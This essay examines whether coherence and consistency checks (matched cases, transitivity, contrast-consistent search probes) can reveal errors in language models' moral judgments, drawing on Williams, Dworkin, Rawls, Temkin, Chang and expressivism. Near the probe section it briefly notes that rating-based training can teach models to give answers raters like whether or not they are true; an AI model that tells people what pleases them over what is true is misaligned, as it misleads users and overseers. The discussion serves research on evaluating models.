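Queloz describes truths about value as inconsistent, which is a stronger claim than many of the examples require. In the case of the lie to a friend, honesty and kindness each supply a pro tanto reason, which counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. The two reasons oppose each other but don't contradict each other, so a good filter would keep both. Pluralists could therefore accept a fully consistent list of pro tanto reasons, but they would still deny that we can infer from it what somebody ought to do overall.

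*Ethical Consistency*, an essay Williams first published in 1965, argues that moral conflicts can be more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If I find that two of my beliefs conflict and decide that one is false, I no longer hold it. But a desire can survive my decision not to act on it, and Williams argued that an obligation can too. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Even if we thought he had to do it, we would be appalled if he felt no regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* says that rationality requires us to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but does not require us to think the same of ethical conflicts.

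As Fives (2024) objects in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, Williams's argument from regret needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Regret can also be explained without two true obligations, since we can regret losing something good even when we had no duty to keep it. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, argued that people with a good upbringing will feel bad about breaking a generally useful rule even when breaking it is right. Regret is good evidence that Agamemnon gave up something of great value, but weaker evidence that he both ought and ought not, all things considered, to have killed his daughter. Williams also proposed changing the logic of "ought" to allow for such conflicts. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of conflict but considers this change to the logic too crude.

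### Systems without conflict

Utilitarians think there is only one basic value, usually well-being or the satisfaction of preferences. When honesty and kindness conflict, they ask which choice would produce more of that value. If utilitarianism is true, every moral verdict follows from one principle and the facts about consequences, so moral truths are as connected as those facts, and we could calculate the verdicts we were missing. The psychologist Joshua Greene favours a utilitarian approach to AI partly for this reason, arguing that we need to make our values clear and consistent before we put them into machines. The convenience of such a system gives us no reason to believe that utilitarianism is true.

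Kantians instead rule out conflicts between duties on the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they can do. If I cannot keep both of two promises, I cannot have a duty to keep both, so at least one of the apparent duties was not real. Kant did allow that the grounds of two duties could conflict, which resembles a conflict between pro tanto reasons. The principle guarantees that true statements of duty are consistent, but it doesn't determine which promise to keep.

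Queloz doubts that moral truth could be this tidy, because our values come from many traditions that have been mixed together over time. Anyone who thinks these values form a perfect system must explain how that happened. This argument is strong if moral truths depend on our practices. If they don't, the history explains only why our moral beliefs are untidy. Mathematics also has an untidy history, including centuries of confusion about negative numbers and infinitesimals, yet nobody concludes that mathematical truths conflict. A utilitarian can say that many of the values we inherited are mistaken.

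Even if moral truth forms a system, coherence alone won't tell us which system it is. Utilitarians usually say that we may kill one innocent person to save five others, and Kantians usually disagree. A model could consistently follow either view across thousands of questions. This is the alternative systems objection again, and here we can't settle the matter by observation.

### Dworkin's unity of value

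Dworkin accepted that there are many values but denied that they conflict. *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes* (Winter, 2015) therefore classifies him as an unusual kind of pluralist. The political philosopher Carl Knight quotes Dworkin's name for the position, "full value holism". It holds that each of our convictions about what is good, right or beautiful helps to support all the others.

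In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin said that the universe contains no moral particles that could make a moral claim true. In his view, we can support a moral claim only with a moral argument, which will appeal to some other value. Defending that value means appealing to yet another, so a complete defence of any value would eventually draw on all the rest. He also held that if two of our values seem to conflict, we have misunderstood at least one of them.

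The standard example is taxing the rich to pay for everyone's health care, which seems to sacrifice liberty for equality. As a review in The New York Review of Books explains, Dworkin distinguishes freedom, the ability to do as one wishes, from liberty, the ability to do what one has a right to do. He argues that people have no right to keep more than a fair distribution would give them, so fair taxes restrict their freedom but not their liberty. Democracy seems to conflict with both liberty and equality, since a majority can vote for unjust laws. Dworkin replies that a real democracy is a partnership in which political decisions give equal weight to the effects on each citizen, so unjust laws are undemocratic even if most people vote for them. He compares the search for such definitions to solving simultaneous equations.

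An obvious objection is that Dworkin removes conflicts between values only by redefining them. In an absurd example from Winter, security would conflict less with civil liberties if "security" meant safety from all violence except terrorist attacks that we can prevent only by violating civil liberties. Dworkin guards against this by requiring each new definition to be plausible in its own right and to fit what people already care about in the value. Winter calls this a sensible way to approach an apparent conflict, but argues that sometimes no definition meets these requirements. In his example, an epidemic strikes a society that already distributes resources as Dworkin recommends. Equality requires basic health care for everyone, and a small group with medical talent could stop the disease if all of them practised. The state has tried in good faith to secure their work and failed. Winter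 argues that liberty and equality conflict here even as Dworkin defines them.

A language model that revises its answers until they agree has the same problem, because it can remove almost any contradiction by adding a qualification or changing what a word means. Queloz compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which astronomers kept consistent with observations of the planets by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. When a model's moral answers agree after revision, we need to check that it still uses "liberty" and "harm" in the same sense as before.

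Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, disputes the claim that every moral truth rests on others. If a particular experience is good, then plausibly something about it, such as its pleasantness, must make it good. But there may be no further explanation of why pleasure in general is good. If some general moral truths have no support from anything else, we could not recover them from other moral truths if they were missing from a model's training text. They would be more like the statement that there is exactly one x in the grid, which none of the other statements imply.

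In the talk, Dworkin says that coherence makes people responsible for their convictions but does not necessarily make the convictions true. Two people could each work out a perfectly integrated set of values and still disagree. So even a defender of the unity of value would not treat a model's coherence as proof that it was right. Dworkin's view does support treating a conflict between values as a sign that our understanding of one of them needs work.

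### Can anyone learn morality without a pattern?

Jonathan Dancy's particularism holds that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from a library, Dancy says, I no longer have any reason to return it to you. Many pluralists disagree with particularism about some features. They think that honesty, for example, always counts in favour of an act, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it. If Dancy is right, a model could do little to check one moral judgment against another, because what counted in one case might not count in the next.

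Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that we learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give us no basis for applying the word to new ones. Since we do apply it to new cases, and understand one another when we do, there must be such a pattern.

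John McDowell offers particularists a possible answer. He argued that the things a moral word applies to may look like a random collection to anyone who does not share the concerns behind it. We would then learn the pattern by coming to share those concerns. Dancy's examples are also less damaging to principles than they appear, because a principle can include its own exceptions, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it" covers the stolen book. The particularist must claim that no finite list of exceptions would be enough, and a few examples can't establish that.

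Language models give some evidence about learning of this kind, because they extend moral judgments from a finite body of text to situations the text never described. *Artificial Persons* (2026) says that frontier models "already exhibit considerable normative competence". The essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, from the Cosmos Institute, says that these models decide for millions of users which requests to answer and which to deflect, and that they are highly capable at this kind of normative reasoning. These are philosophers' judgments rather than measurements, but if they are even roughly right, much of human moral judgment follows patterns that a learner can pick up.

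This does not refute Queloz, who argued only that models would find ethics harder without systematic truth to help them. Models have had other help, including a huge number of recorded moral judgments and people's ratings of their answers. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument, applied to a model, shows that the judgments it learned from follow a pattern. But those judgments can be wrong in a patterned way, and a model would have learned the slaveholding society's opinions about who deserved freedom quite easily.

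### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have their own coherence method, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He adapted an idea that Nelson Goodman had applied to the rules of logic. We begin with our considered judgments, the ones we make confidently, calmly, and with no personal stake in the answer. We then look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise one or the other, and we continue until our principles and judgments agree.

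For example, I may believe that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and also that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor pleasure. Once I learn how the animals live, the two beliefs conflict. I could stop eating meat, decide that the pleasure is not minor, or restrict the principle to human suffering. The method doesn't determine which I should choose, but following it requires me to consider how each change would affect my other judgments. If I restrict the principle to humans, I may have trouble explaining why it is wrong to torture a cat. Norman Daniels later distinguished this narrow procedure from wide reflective equilibrium, which also includes rival moral theories and background theories about people and societies.

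Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that such a method might only reshuffle our prejudices. Brandt argued that making beliefs more coherent does not make them better justified unless some of them are credible for a reason other than coherence. Hurka notes that Dworkin never answers this common objection. It matters for Dworkin's reply to evolutionary debunking, which is that the origins of our moral beliefs are irrelevant because their coherence with one another shows them to be true. If some of the beliefs must first be credible on their own, and evolution undermines that credibility, their coherence can't restore it.

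Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the complaint in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010) by imagining somebody whose considered judgments include the view that we are sometimes morally required to kill people at random. This person could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, bring every other belief into line, and still hold an unreasonable view. We could prevent this by allowing only reasonable judgments as starting points, but then we would do most of the sorting of good moral beliefs from bad ones before applying the method.

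Daniels defends wide equilibrium by arguing that it can expose prejudice, because it brings in theories that did not come from the judgments under test. For example, a sound psychological theory would lead us to reject the belief that women are unfit for public office. Daniels also points out that even in science we need theories to explain why observations are credible. He thinks it is premature to dismiss moral judgments because we do not yet have such an explanation for them. T. M. Scanlon argues that there is no real alternative to the method, because anyone who rejects it must give reasons for trusting something else, and weighing those reasons against everything else we believe is another use of the method.

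Scanlon's reply is persuasive as advice to a person deciding what to think, but it helps much less when we want to check somebody else's views, or a model's. The person who believes in random killing also has to start from their own judgments, and we still would not trust the result. A model's starting judgments come from its training text and the people who rated its answers, so Brandt's demand applies to it directly. Daniels's first reply suggests how a model could do better than make its existing views consistent, since it has learned a great deal of psychology, history and economics that it could use to challenge its moral judgments. That would work best on prejudices that rest on factual mistakes.

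### When political opinions fit too well

In American politics, people who support gun control also tend to support abortion rights, higher taxes on the rich and action on climate change. Hrishikesh Joshi argues in "What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?" (2020) that such clusters of views should worry the people who hold them. Joshi calls issues orthogonal when an answer to one gives no reason for a particular answer to another. For example, whether a fetus has a right to life seems unrelated to whether a carbon tax would work.

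Suppose two parties disagree about ten unrelated yes-or-no issues. If each party is equally likely to be right on each issue, a given party has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten. Someone who agrees with that party on every issue should expect to be right about five.

A loyal supporter can reply that her party is not guessing, and is right much more often than chance. But when the parties disagree on a yes-or-no issue, one can be right only if the other is wrong. The other party would then have to be wrong much more often than chance, on unrelated subjects. Ignorance wouldn't explain this, because people who knew nothing would be right about half the time. Something would have to be leading them to false beliefs on one issue after another, and Joshi finds it hard to think of a psychologically plausible explanation.

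Joshi's argument depends on the issues being orthogonal. One deep value, such as respect for tradition or concern for the poor, might link many of them, so that a party with the correct value would be right about them all. Some clusters probably have such links, but if the links were strong, we would expect similar clusters everywhere. In 2019, Malka, Lelkes and Soto compared surveys from 99 countries and found that culturally conservative people more often leaned left on economics than right. American parties have also exchanged positions on free trade. These facts suggest that the clusters owe more to the history of coalitions than to a shared principle. Joshi's argument also does not show which of a partisan's opinions are false, or that somebody with an unusual mixture of views is more likely to be right.

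In politics, unlike geography, being able to predict a model's answers on one topic from its answers on another can therefore be a reason for doubt. A model's statements about Paris may let us predict its statements about Prague because the places stand in definite relations to each other. But if we can predict what it says about carbon taxes from what it says about guns, it has probably learned how partisans talk. A method that rewards joint predictability would favour these partisan answers, although on Joshi's argument we should be less confident of them as a set. We can distinguish the two cases by asking whether one claim gives a reason for the other. Somebody who thinks that a human embryo has a full right to life has a reason to oppose both abortion and research that destroys embryos, but that belief gives them no reason to accept either party's position on carbon taxes.

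### Connections that survive without a single system

Queloz's conclusion about gaps is more secure than the conclusion about errors. We can doubt that missing moral truths are deducible from the rest if we accept only that values are often incommensurable. Doubting that contradictions indicate error requires the much stronger claim that even complete and carefully stated moral verdicts can conflict and both be true, which a pluralist need not accept.

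Queloz discusses a comparison between ethics and science. Nancy Cartwright argues that the sciences form a patchwork of models, not a pyramid with physics at the top, but there are "pockets of precise order" within particular sciences, where an inconsistency is good evidence of a mistake. Queloz replies that all the sciences describe one material world and that nothing comparable unites ethics. This is a good reason not to expect a single system of ethics, but a pocket of order is enough for finding mistakes within that pocket.

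Nearly everyone, including Dancy, accepts at least one connection in ethics: two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If a model says that Anna's lie was permissible and Maria's was wrong, and the cases differ only in the name, then at least one answer is mistaken. We can conclude this without knowing how much honesty matters or whether values form a system. The check becomes less certain as the cases differ more, because a pluralist or particularist can say that a new detail changed the balance of reasons. We can then ask which detail mattered and test whether the model treats it the same way elsewhere.

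Other connections depend on facts. If a model opposes a minimum wage because it would increase poverty, but says in another answer that it would reduce poverty, the model has contradicted itself about economics and lost its support for the moral claim. Queloz also sees a use for such checks, writing in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, another 2025 paper, that trying to fit judgments together can reveal hidden tensions among them. Queloz adds that how systematic we need a model to be depends on what we want the system for.

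Sometimes two answers disagree and neither is mistaken. Queloz gives the example of choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. Even after we list every consideration, the answer may still depend on what matters most to the person choosing, so two people in similar positions could correctly decide differently. Muriel Leuenberger (2025) argues in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* that the personal nature of such decisions is a reason to prefer general advisers to ones that adapt to each user. Queloz (2025) replies in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that the lack of system in ethics limits both kinds. If Queloz is right about such choices, a model that recommends philosophy to one user and consulting to another has not necessarily contradicted itself, and no answer key could contain one correct recommendation for everybody. Whether slavery is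 wrong, however, does not depend on what matters most to the person asking.

The hardest cases are public questions on which people weigh the same considerations differently. One model might permit euthanasia because it gives more weight to a patient's choice, while another might forbid it because it gives more weight to protecting patients from pressure. Both could get the medical facts right and apply their weights consistently to every patient, yet still reach conflicting answers. Further checks for consistency or factual accuracy would not show which model had the weights wrong.

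## Which rules of logic hold for moral claims

Finding a contradiction requires rules about which claims can be true together. In the Prague example, the rule was that two cities cannot each be west of the other. Checking a model's moral answers for contradictions requires similar rules. CCS relies on a rule about negation, tests with matched cases rely on the rule that like cases deserve like verdicts, and ICM lets a researcher choose which combinations of labels count as contradictory. If true moral claims can break one of these rules, a method that enforces it will sometimes reject a true claim.

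### How a dilemma becomes a contradiction

Mary has promised one friend to meet her at the airport at seven, and another friend to meet him at a distant gym at the same time. Beirlaen uses this case to illustrate what Williams meant by a moral conflict:

1. Mary ought to go to the airport.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. Mary cannot do both.

These three claims are consistent as they stand. Even "Mary ought to go to the airport" and "Mary ought not to go to the airport" do not strictly contradict each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out. What contradicts "Mary ought to go" is "it is not the case that Mary ought to go", which would be true if she were free to do as she liked. We get a contradiction only by adding two principles:

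4. If somebody ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
5. If somebody ought to do something, she can do it ("ought implies can").

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that Mary ought to do both. Claims 3 and 5 imply that it is not the case that she ought to do both, so at least one of the five claims must be false.

Williams rejected agglomeration. He observed that someone in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each of the two things, but not that she ought to do both. *Agglomeration of 'Ought'* compares this to shopping for a car, where Alice may be able to afford a Prius or a Camry but not both.

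But ordinary reasoning needs some version of the principle. Beirlaen borrows an example from John Horty in which the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to perform alternative service, but the standard derivation starts by combining the two duties, which we can't do if we reject agglomeration entirely. Beirlaen suggests combining duties only when the person can fulfil both, which would allow it for Smith but not for Mary. A consistency check with the same restriction would stop flagging cases like Mary's, even when one of the supposed duties is a mistake.

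E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead gave up "ought implies can". If a borrower gambles away the money she owes, she can't repay it, but many people would say that she still ought to. One could reply that she ought not to have gambled, and that she now ought to repay as much as she can. The principle is hard to give up for a model that advises people on what to do next.

W. D. Ross avoided the contradiction by rejecting 1 or 2. He held that particular circumstances can override any moral rule, so a promise gives Mary only a pro tanto reason to keep it. If the friend at the airport is stranded and the friend at the gym only wants company, she ought to go to the airport, and 2 is false as a claim about what she ought to do overall. This works less well when both duties come from the same rule and are equally strong, because neither can override the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's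 Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Philosophers who deny that there are real dilemmas usually say that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, which she can do. We would say the same of a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people. Some philosophers find this reply less convincing for Sophie, because every option she has seems wrong.

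Ruth Barcan Marcus accepted that real dilemmas exist but denied that they make our moral rules inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep her client's secrets and a duty to tell the court if her client lies under oath. These duties often conflict, but they wouldn't in a world where clients never lied under oath. Williams mentions somebody who believes that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting. He couldn't follow both rules in any possible world. Marcus's definition distinguishes these two cases, so it is a good test for a model's general principles. It doesn't help with Mary, though, because the derivation concerns what she ought to do tonight.

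A second derivation uses principles that are harder to reject, according to the encyclopedia. One is that no act is both obligatory and wrong. The other is that if an obligatory act inevitably brings about a second act, the second is obligatory too. Going to the gym inevitably keeps Mary away from the airport. So if she ought to go to both, she also ought to stay away from the airport, which makes going there both obligatory and wrong. Giving up agglomeration or "ought implies can" does not block this argument.

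Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the principle about what an act brings about. Versions of it have odd consequences. For example, I can bandage a wounded stranger only if somebody is wounded, so my duty to bandage her seems to imply that somebody ought to be wounded. Few want to reject the other principle. Lemmon, himself a defender of dilemmas, thought that a logic of duty without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. A model's conclusion that an act is, all things considered, both obligatory and wrong is therefore almost certainly mistaken, but its advice to Mary that she ought to keep each of her promises may be correct.

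A model's claims also don't contradict each other merely because they give two people incompatible duties. Suppose a lifeboat has one place left, and each of two parents ought to get their own child into it. The parents can't both succeed, but this doesn't violate the principles above, which concern what a single person ought to do.

### Wrong or not wrong

CCS relies on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. This rule combines non-contradiction (they are not both true) with excluded middle (they are not both false). Defenders of moral dilemmas generally accept non-contradiction. Williams gave up agglomeration to avoid the contradiction that it both is and is not the case that Mary ought to do both things.

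A more practical difficulty is that many pairs of moral sentences look like negations but aren't. "It was good of her to call" and "it was bad of her to call" are both false if the call made no difference. "You ought to learn Italian" and "you ought not to learn Italian" are both false if the choice is up to you. A probe trained on such pairs would have to label one sentence in each pair true, even when both are false. "Wrong" and "not wrong" avoid the problem, and so do "wrong" and "permissible" if there are moral facts.

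Even with a proper negation, excluded middle may fail in borderline cases. Eating one grape in a supermarket without paying is hardly wrong, and walking out with a crate of them is clearly wrong, but it's hard to believe that a single extra grape ever makes the difference. Philosophers disagree about how to treat vague words like "wrong". Epistemicists think there is an exact number of grapes at which the act becomes wrong, but that we can't find it out. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable ways to make "wrong" precise, and that a claim is true only if it is true on all of them. If forty grapes is a borderline case, then "taking forty grapes is either wrong or not wrong" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line, but neither "it is wrong" nor "it is not wrong" is true. Other philosophers reject excluded middle outright or say that truth comes in degrees.

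CCS's assumption is false for borderline cases unless the epistemicists are right. CCS also rewards a probe for confidence, so training would discourage the probe from giving both sentences a probability of 50 percent. Debate has a similar problem, because a judge who must pick a winner will do so even when neither side is right.

How much this matters depends on how many moral questions are indeterminate. We can leave out cases like the forty grapes if they are the only ones, but if questions about euthanasia and abortion are also indeterminate, the assumption fails where people would most want to use the method. Disagreement alone is poor evidence that a question is indeterminate, since people once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and that question had an answer.

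### Like cases alike

The comparison of Anna's lie with Maria's relies on the principle that acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* supports this principle with the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. The example is meant to show that a second act exactly like the first, with the same sum, method, betrayal of trust and consequences, could not be right. Following R. M. Hare, philosophers say that the moral properties of an act supervene on its other properties.

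Several philosophers have questioned this, but most of their objections don't affect tests that use matched cases. Gideon Rosen argues that moral principles might be different in some very distant possible world, so an act just like the manager's could be right there. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that we can conceive of a world where utilitarianism is true and an otherwise identical world where Kantianism is true. A matched test compares two cases in the same world, so it needs only weak supervenience, which allows moral principles to vary between worlds but not within one.

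Jonathan Dancy and Debbie Roberts raise a different doubt, about words such as "brave" that both describe and evaluate. They suggest that we can't always explain in purely non-moral terms why an act was brave. But their point is about explanation, and according to the encyclopedia, it is still very hard to believe that Doris's act could be brave in one world and not in another that was otherwise exactly the same.

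For a tester, it is more important to decide which properties count as differences. If being Anna counted, Anna's lie and Maria's would always differ in a relevant way, and swapping the names would test nothing. The encyclopedia calls it plausible that moral properties depend only on repeatable properties, meaning those that different individuals can share, which excludes being Anna. This restriction still allows loyalty, because "being the agent's daughter" is repeatable. Anna may favour her own daughter if Maria may favour hers.

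Joseph Raz objects that we can't learn from supervenience which features of an act make it right or wrong. So if a researcher changes a patient's age from 30 to 80 and the model's verdict changes, we can't use supervenience to determine whether the model has made a mistake.

### Chains of "better than"

If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then surely A is better than C. This principle, transitivity, lets us choose among seven cars by comparing two at a time and discarding the worse one. It would also let a researcher check a model's moral rankings, because a model that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A must be wrong about at least one pair.

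In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports putting two questions to thousands of people. The first was whether it would be better to suffer a pain for some time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Temkin estimates that over 95 percent chose the shorter, more intense pain. The second was which of two very long lives would be better, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, or one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Over 95 percent again agreed, choosing the life without torture however long the lives were.

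These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) gives a numerical version from Stuart Rachels. Life A contains one year of agony, and life B contains two years of slightly milder pain. The duration keeps doubling and the pain keeps getting slightly milder until life Z, which contains 2²⁵ years (about 33.6 million) of something like a hangnail. Each life seems better than the next, so by transitivity A should be better than Z, but to most people Z seems far better than A.

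Rachels (1998) concludes that transitivity is false. One explanation, which Rachels takes from Temkin, is that different factors may matter in different comparisons. Duration might determine which of A and B is better, since their pains are almost equally intense, but hardly matter between A and Z, where one life contains torture and the other doesn't. Temkin used to reject transitivity as well, but now says only that we must give up either transitivity or one of the two common judgments. He is reluctant to give up any of them and can't decide which should go.

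Nebel defends transitivity by adding three years of ecstasy to every life on the list. Suppose that this, or some other number of years, is just enough to make A neutral, neither good nor bad. Life D, with eight years of severe pain, is then bad overall. Each later life seems worse than the one before, and anything worse than something bad must itself be bad, so Z is bad. But A still seems worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the supposition that it is neutral. This argument doesn't assume transitivity. To reject it while keeping all the comparisons, a critic of transitivity would have to say that something bad can be better than something that isn't bad, or that nothing is good or bad at all. Both seem less believable than the claim that one of the original comparisons is wrong.

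It is harder to say which one. Nebel tentatively suggests that the argument works like the puzzle about the grapes, and Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that at least some arguments of this type arise from vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that some items in such a series are only "almost better" than the next, a relation that can form a cycle. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* offers a psychological explanation, in which people compare similar pains using a rule of thumb that can mislead them.

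A model that ranks options in a circle has therefore probably made a mistake, but we can't tell from the circle which comparison is wrong. Rachels's example has 26 comparisons, and most people would accept every one, so human annotators would probably label them all as correct and their labels wouldn't help us find the mistake. Shorter circles are more useful. If a model ranks three unrelated policies in a circle, we have only three comparisons to examine and no long series of tiny differences.

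### Options on a par

Transitivity is a rule for combining comparisons, and it doesn't imply that every two options can be ranked. Completeness is the principle that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang doubts this principle, and in *The Possibility of Parity* asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Chang's moral example of a pair that is similarly hard to compare is the duty to keep promises and the duty to avoid causing unnecessary pain.

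*Parity of Value* (2007) sets out Chang's reasoning, which starts from the assumption that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. It seems that Mozart+, a slightly more creative Mozart, would still not be more creative than Michelangelo. But if Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, any improvement would put Mozart+ ahead. So they aren't equally creative, even though neither is more creative than the other.

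Chang argues that the two are "on a par", a fourth way in which options can compare, rather than incomparable. Michelangelo is plainly better than Talentlessi, a very bad composer, and so comparable with him. A series of composers, each slightly better than the last, connects Talentlessi to Mozart, and Chang thinks that such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. This step is open to doubt, since similar reasoning about single grapes would make it permissible to take the crate.

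In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend completeness for every comparative in ordinary language, including "better". They acknowledge that many philosophers reject it, especially in ethics. Defenders of completeness can say that one of two artists must be more creative or the two must be equally creative, but that it is unclear which because "more creative" is vague.

Suppose a model says that two policies are equally good because it has no way to say that they are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. It also says that a slightly improved version of the first policy is better than the original but no better than the second. A checker that takes "equally good" literally will find a contradiction, although the model may have described parity as well as the available answers allowed. If the model were instead forced to choose the better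 policy, self-consistency decoding would return whichever one it chose more often, even if neither was better. Offering "neither, and they are not exactly equal" as an answer would avoid both the false contradiction and the unsupported choice.

### If moral claims do not describe facts

The rules so far concern which moral claims can be true together, but expressivists hold that moral sentences do not describe facts. On a simple version of this view, someone who says that tormenting the cat is wrong is expressing disapproval of it, much as they might by saying "boo". If so, we need another explanation of what is wrong with contradictory moral claims, besides that they cannot both be true.

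The best-known difficulty for this view is the Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach developed from an idea of Gottlob Frege's. Consider this argument:

- If tormenting the cat is wrong, then getting your little brother to torment the cat is wrong.
- Tormenting the cat is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to torment the cat is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid. But someone can assert the first premise without disapproving of tormenting the cat, since they are claiming only what follows if tormenting the cat is wrong. If "tormenting the cat is wrong" means disapproval in the second premise and something else in the first, the ambiguity would make the argument invalid.

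Negation raises a similar problem for expressivists. They can explain thinking that lying is wrong as disapproval of lying, and having no view on whether it is wrong as the absence of disapproval. But thinking that lying is not wrong is more than an absence of disapproval, and it isn't disapproval of telling the truth. Expressivists therefore need a further attitude, such as tolerance, and must explain why tolerating lying conflicts with disapproving of it. CCS treats "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" as opposites, so an expressivist needs such an explanation before relying on CCS.

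Expressivists have proposed answers. Simon Blackburn suggested that someone who accepts Geach's premises but rejects the conclusion has attitudes that don't fit together, and that we disapprove of this combination. Allan Gibbard compares moral judgments to plans, which can clash when nobody could carry them all out. If an answer of this kind succeeds, we can still check moral claims for consistency, and a failed check would reveal attitudes that can't sensibly be held together. Many expressivists also call moral claims true, but they mean little more by this than that they accept them. A claim's fit with other attitudes would therefore not be evidence of an independent fact.

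The rule that like cases must be judged alike raises less of a problem. James Klagge formulated supervenience as a rule about judgments, which says that anyone who judges two otherwise identical cases to be morally different makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who deny that there are moral facts can accept this version, because the mistake might be misusing moral words or judging unfairly. Expressivists have traditionally said that the rule follows from the meaning of moral words, though *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism* disputes that explanation.

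Error theorists think that moral sentences are claims about moral facts, but that no such facts exist. On J. L. Mackie's version, "slavery is wrong" is false because nothing has the property of being wrong. "Slavery is permissible" is also false, if it means that morality allows slavery. This pair would then break the rule that one of the two sentences is true. Replacing "permissible" with "not wrong" would restore the rule, but the "not wrong" sentence would be true in every pair, so a perfectly accurate probe would classify every act as not wrong.

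If Mackie is right, claims about what is wrong are false whether or not they cohere, so coherence is no guide to moral truth. One could still check whether a model applies a moral code consistently, as a reader can check whether a novel contradicts itself.

The table assumes that at least some moral claims are true, and rates how safely a method can rely on each rule.

| Rule | Method that relies on it | Who denies or doubts it | How safe it is |
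|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true | CCS; debate, when the sides defend a claim and its negation | Those who think some moral questions have no determinate answer; error theorists accept it for real negations | Safe in clear cases with a real negation; doubtful in borderline ones |
| No act is both obligatory and wrong, all things considered | ICM, if a researcher adds the rule | Very few, even among defenders of dilemmas | Safe for overall verdicts; does not apply to pro tanto reasons |
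| Two duties combine into one | ICM, if a researcher adds the rule | Williams; Beirlaen restricts it | Safe only when the person can fulfil both duties |
| "Ought" implies "can" | ICM, if a researcher adds the rule | Lemmon and Trigg | Fairly safe for advice about what to do next |
| Like cases deserve like verdicts | Tests with matched cases | Dancy and Roberts; Rosen and Hattiangadi doubt only stronger versions | The safest, if the changed detail is clearly irrelevant |
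| "Better than" is transitive | Checks on rankings, including ICM if a researcher adds the rule | Rachels; Temkin is undecided | Fairly safe for short chains; a long circle does not show which step is wrong |
| Any two options are better, worse or equal | Self-consistency decoding and other methods, when they force a choice between two options | Chang; Dorr and colleagues defend it | Unsafe for hard comparisons |

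## Probes trained on contradictory pairs of statements

Training on people's ratings can teach a model to give answers that raters like, whether or not they are true. To avoid this problem, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed looking for truth in a model's activations instead of in what it writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels, using only the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. But many properties besides truth, including political allegiance, follow the same rule.

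### How the method works

CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question, a researcher writes one version that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻), runs the model on both, and records its activations at the last token of each.

The two versions differ in both their last word and their truth, and the last word is much easier to detect. To keep the probe from relying on the last word, the researcher normalizes the activations. Suppose one number in the vector averages 5 across all the yes versions and 1 across all the no versions. Subtracting 5 from that number in every yes version and 1 in every no version makes both averages zero, so the averages no longer distinguish yes from no. Burns and colleagues also divide by each group's standard deviation, though they found this less important. If the correct answer is "yes" to about half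 of the questions, each group contains both true and false versions, so normalizing doesn't remove the difference between true and false.

The probe then multiplies each normalized number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a number p between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the version is true. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

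(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. For example, if the probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is zero only when the probe gives one version 1 and the other 0.

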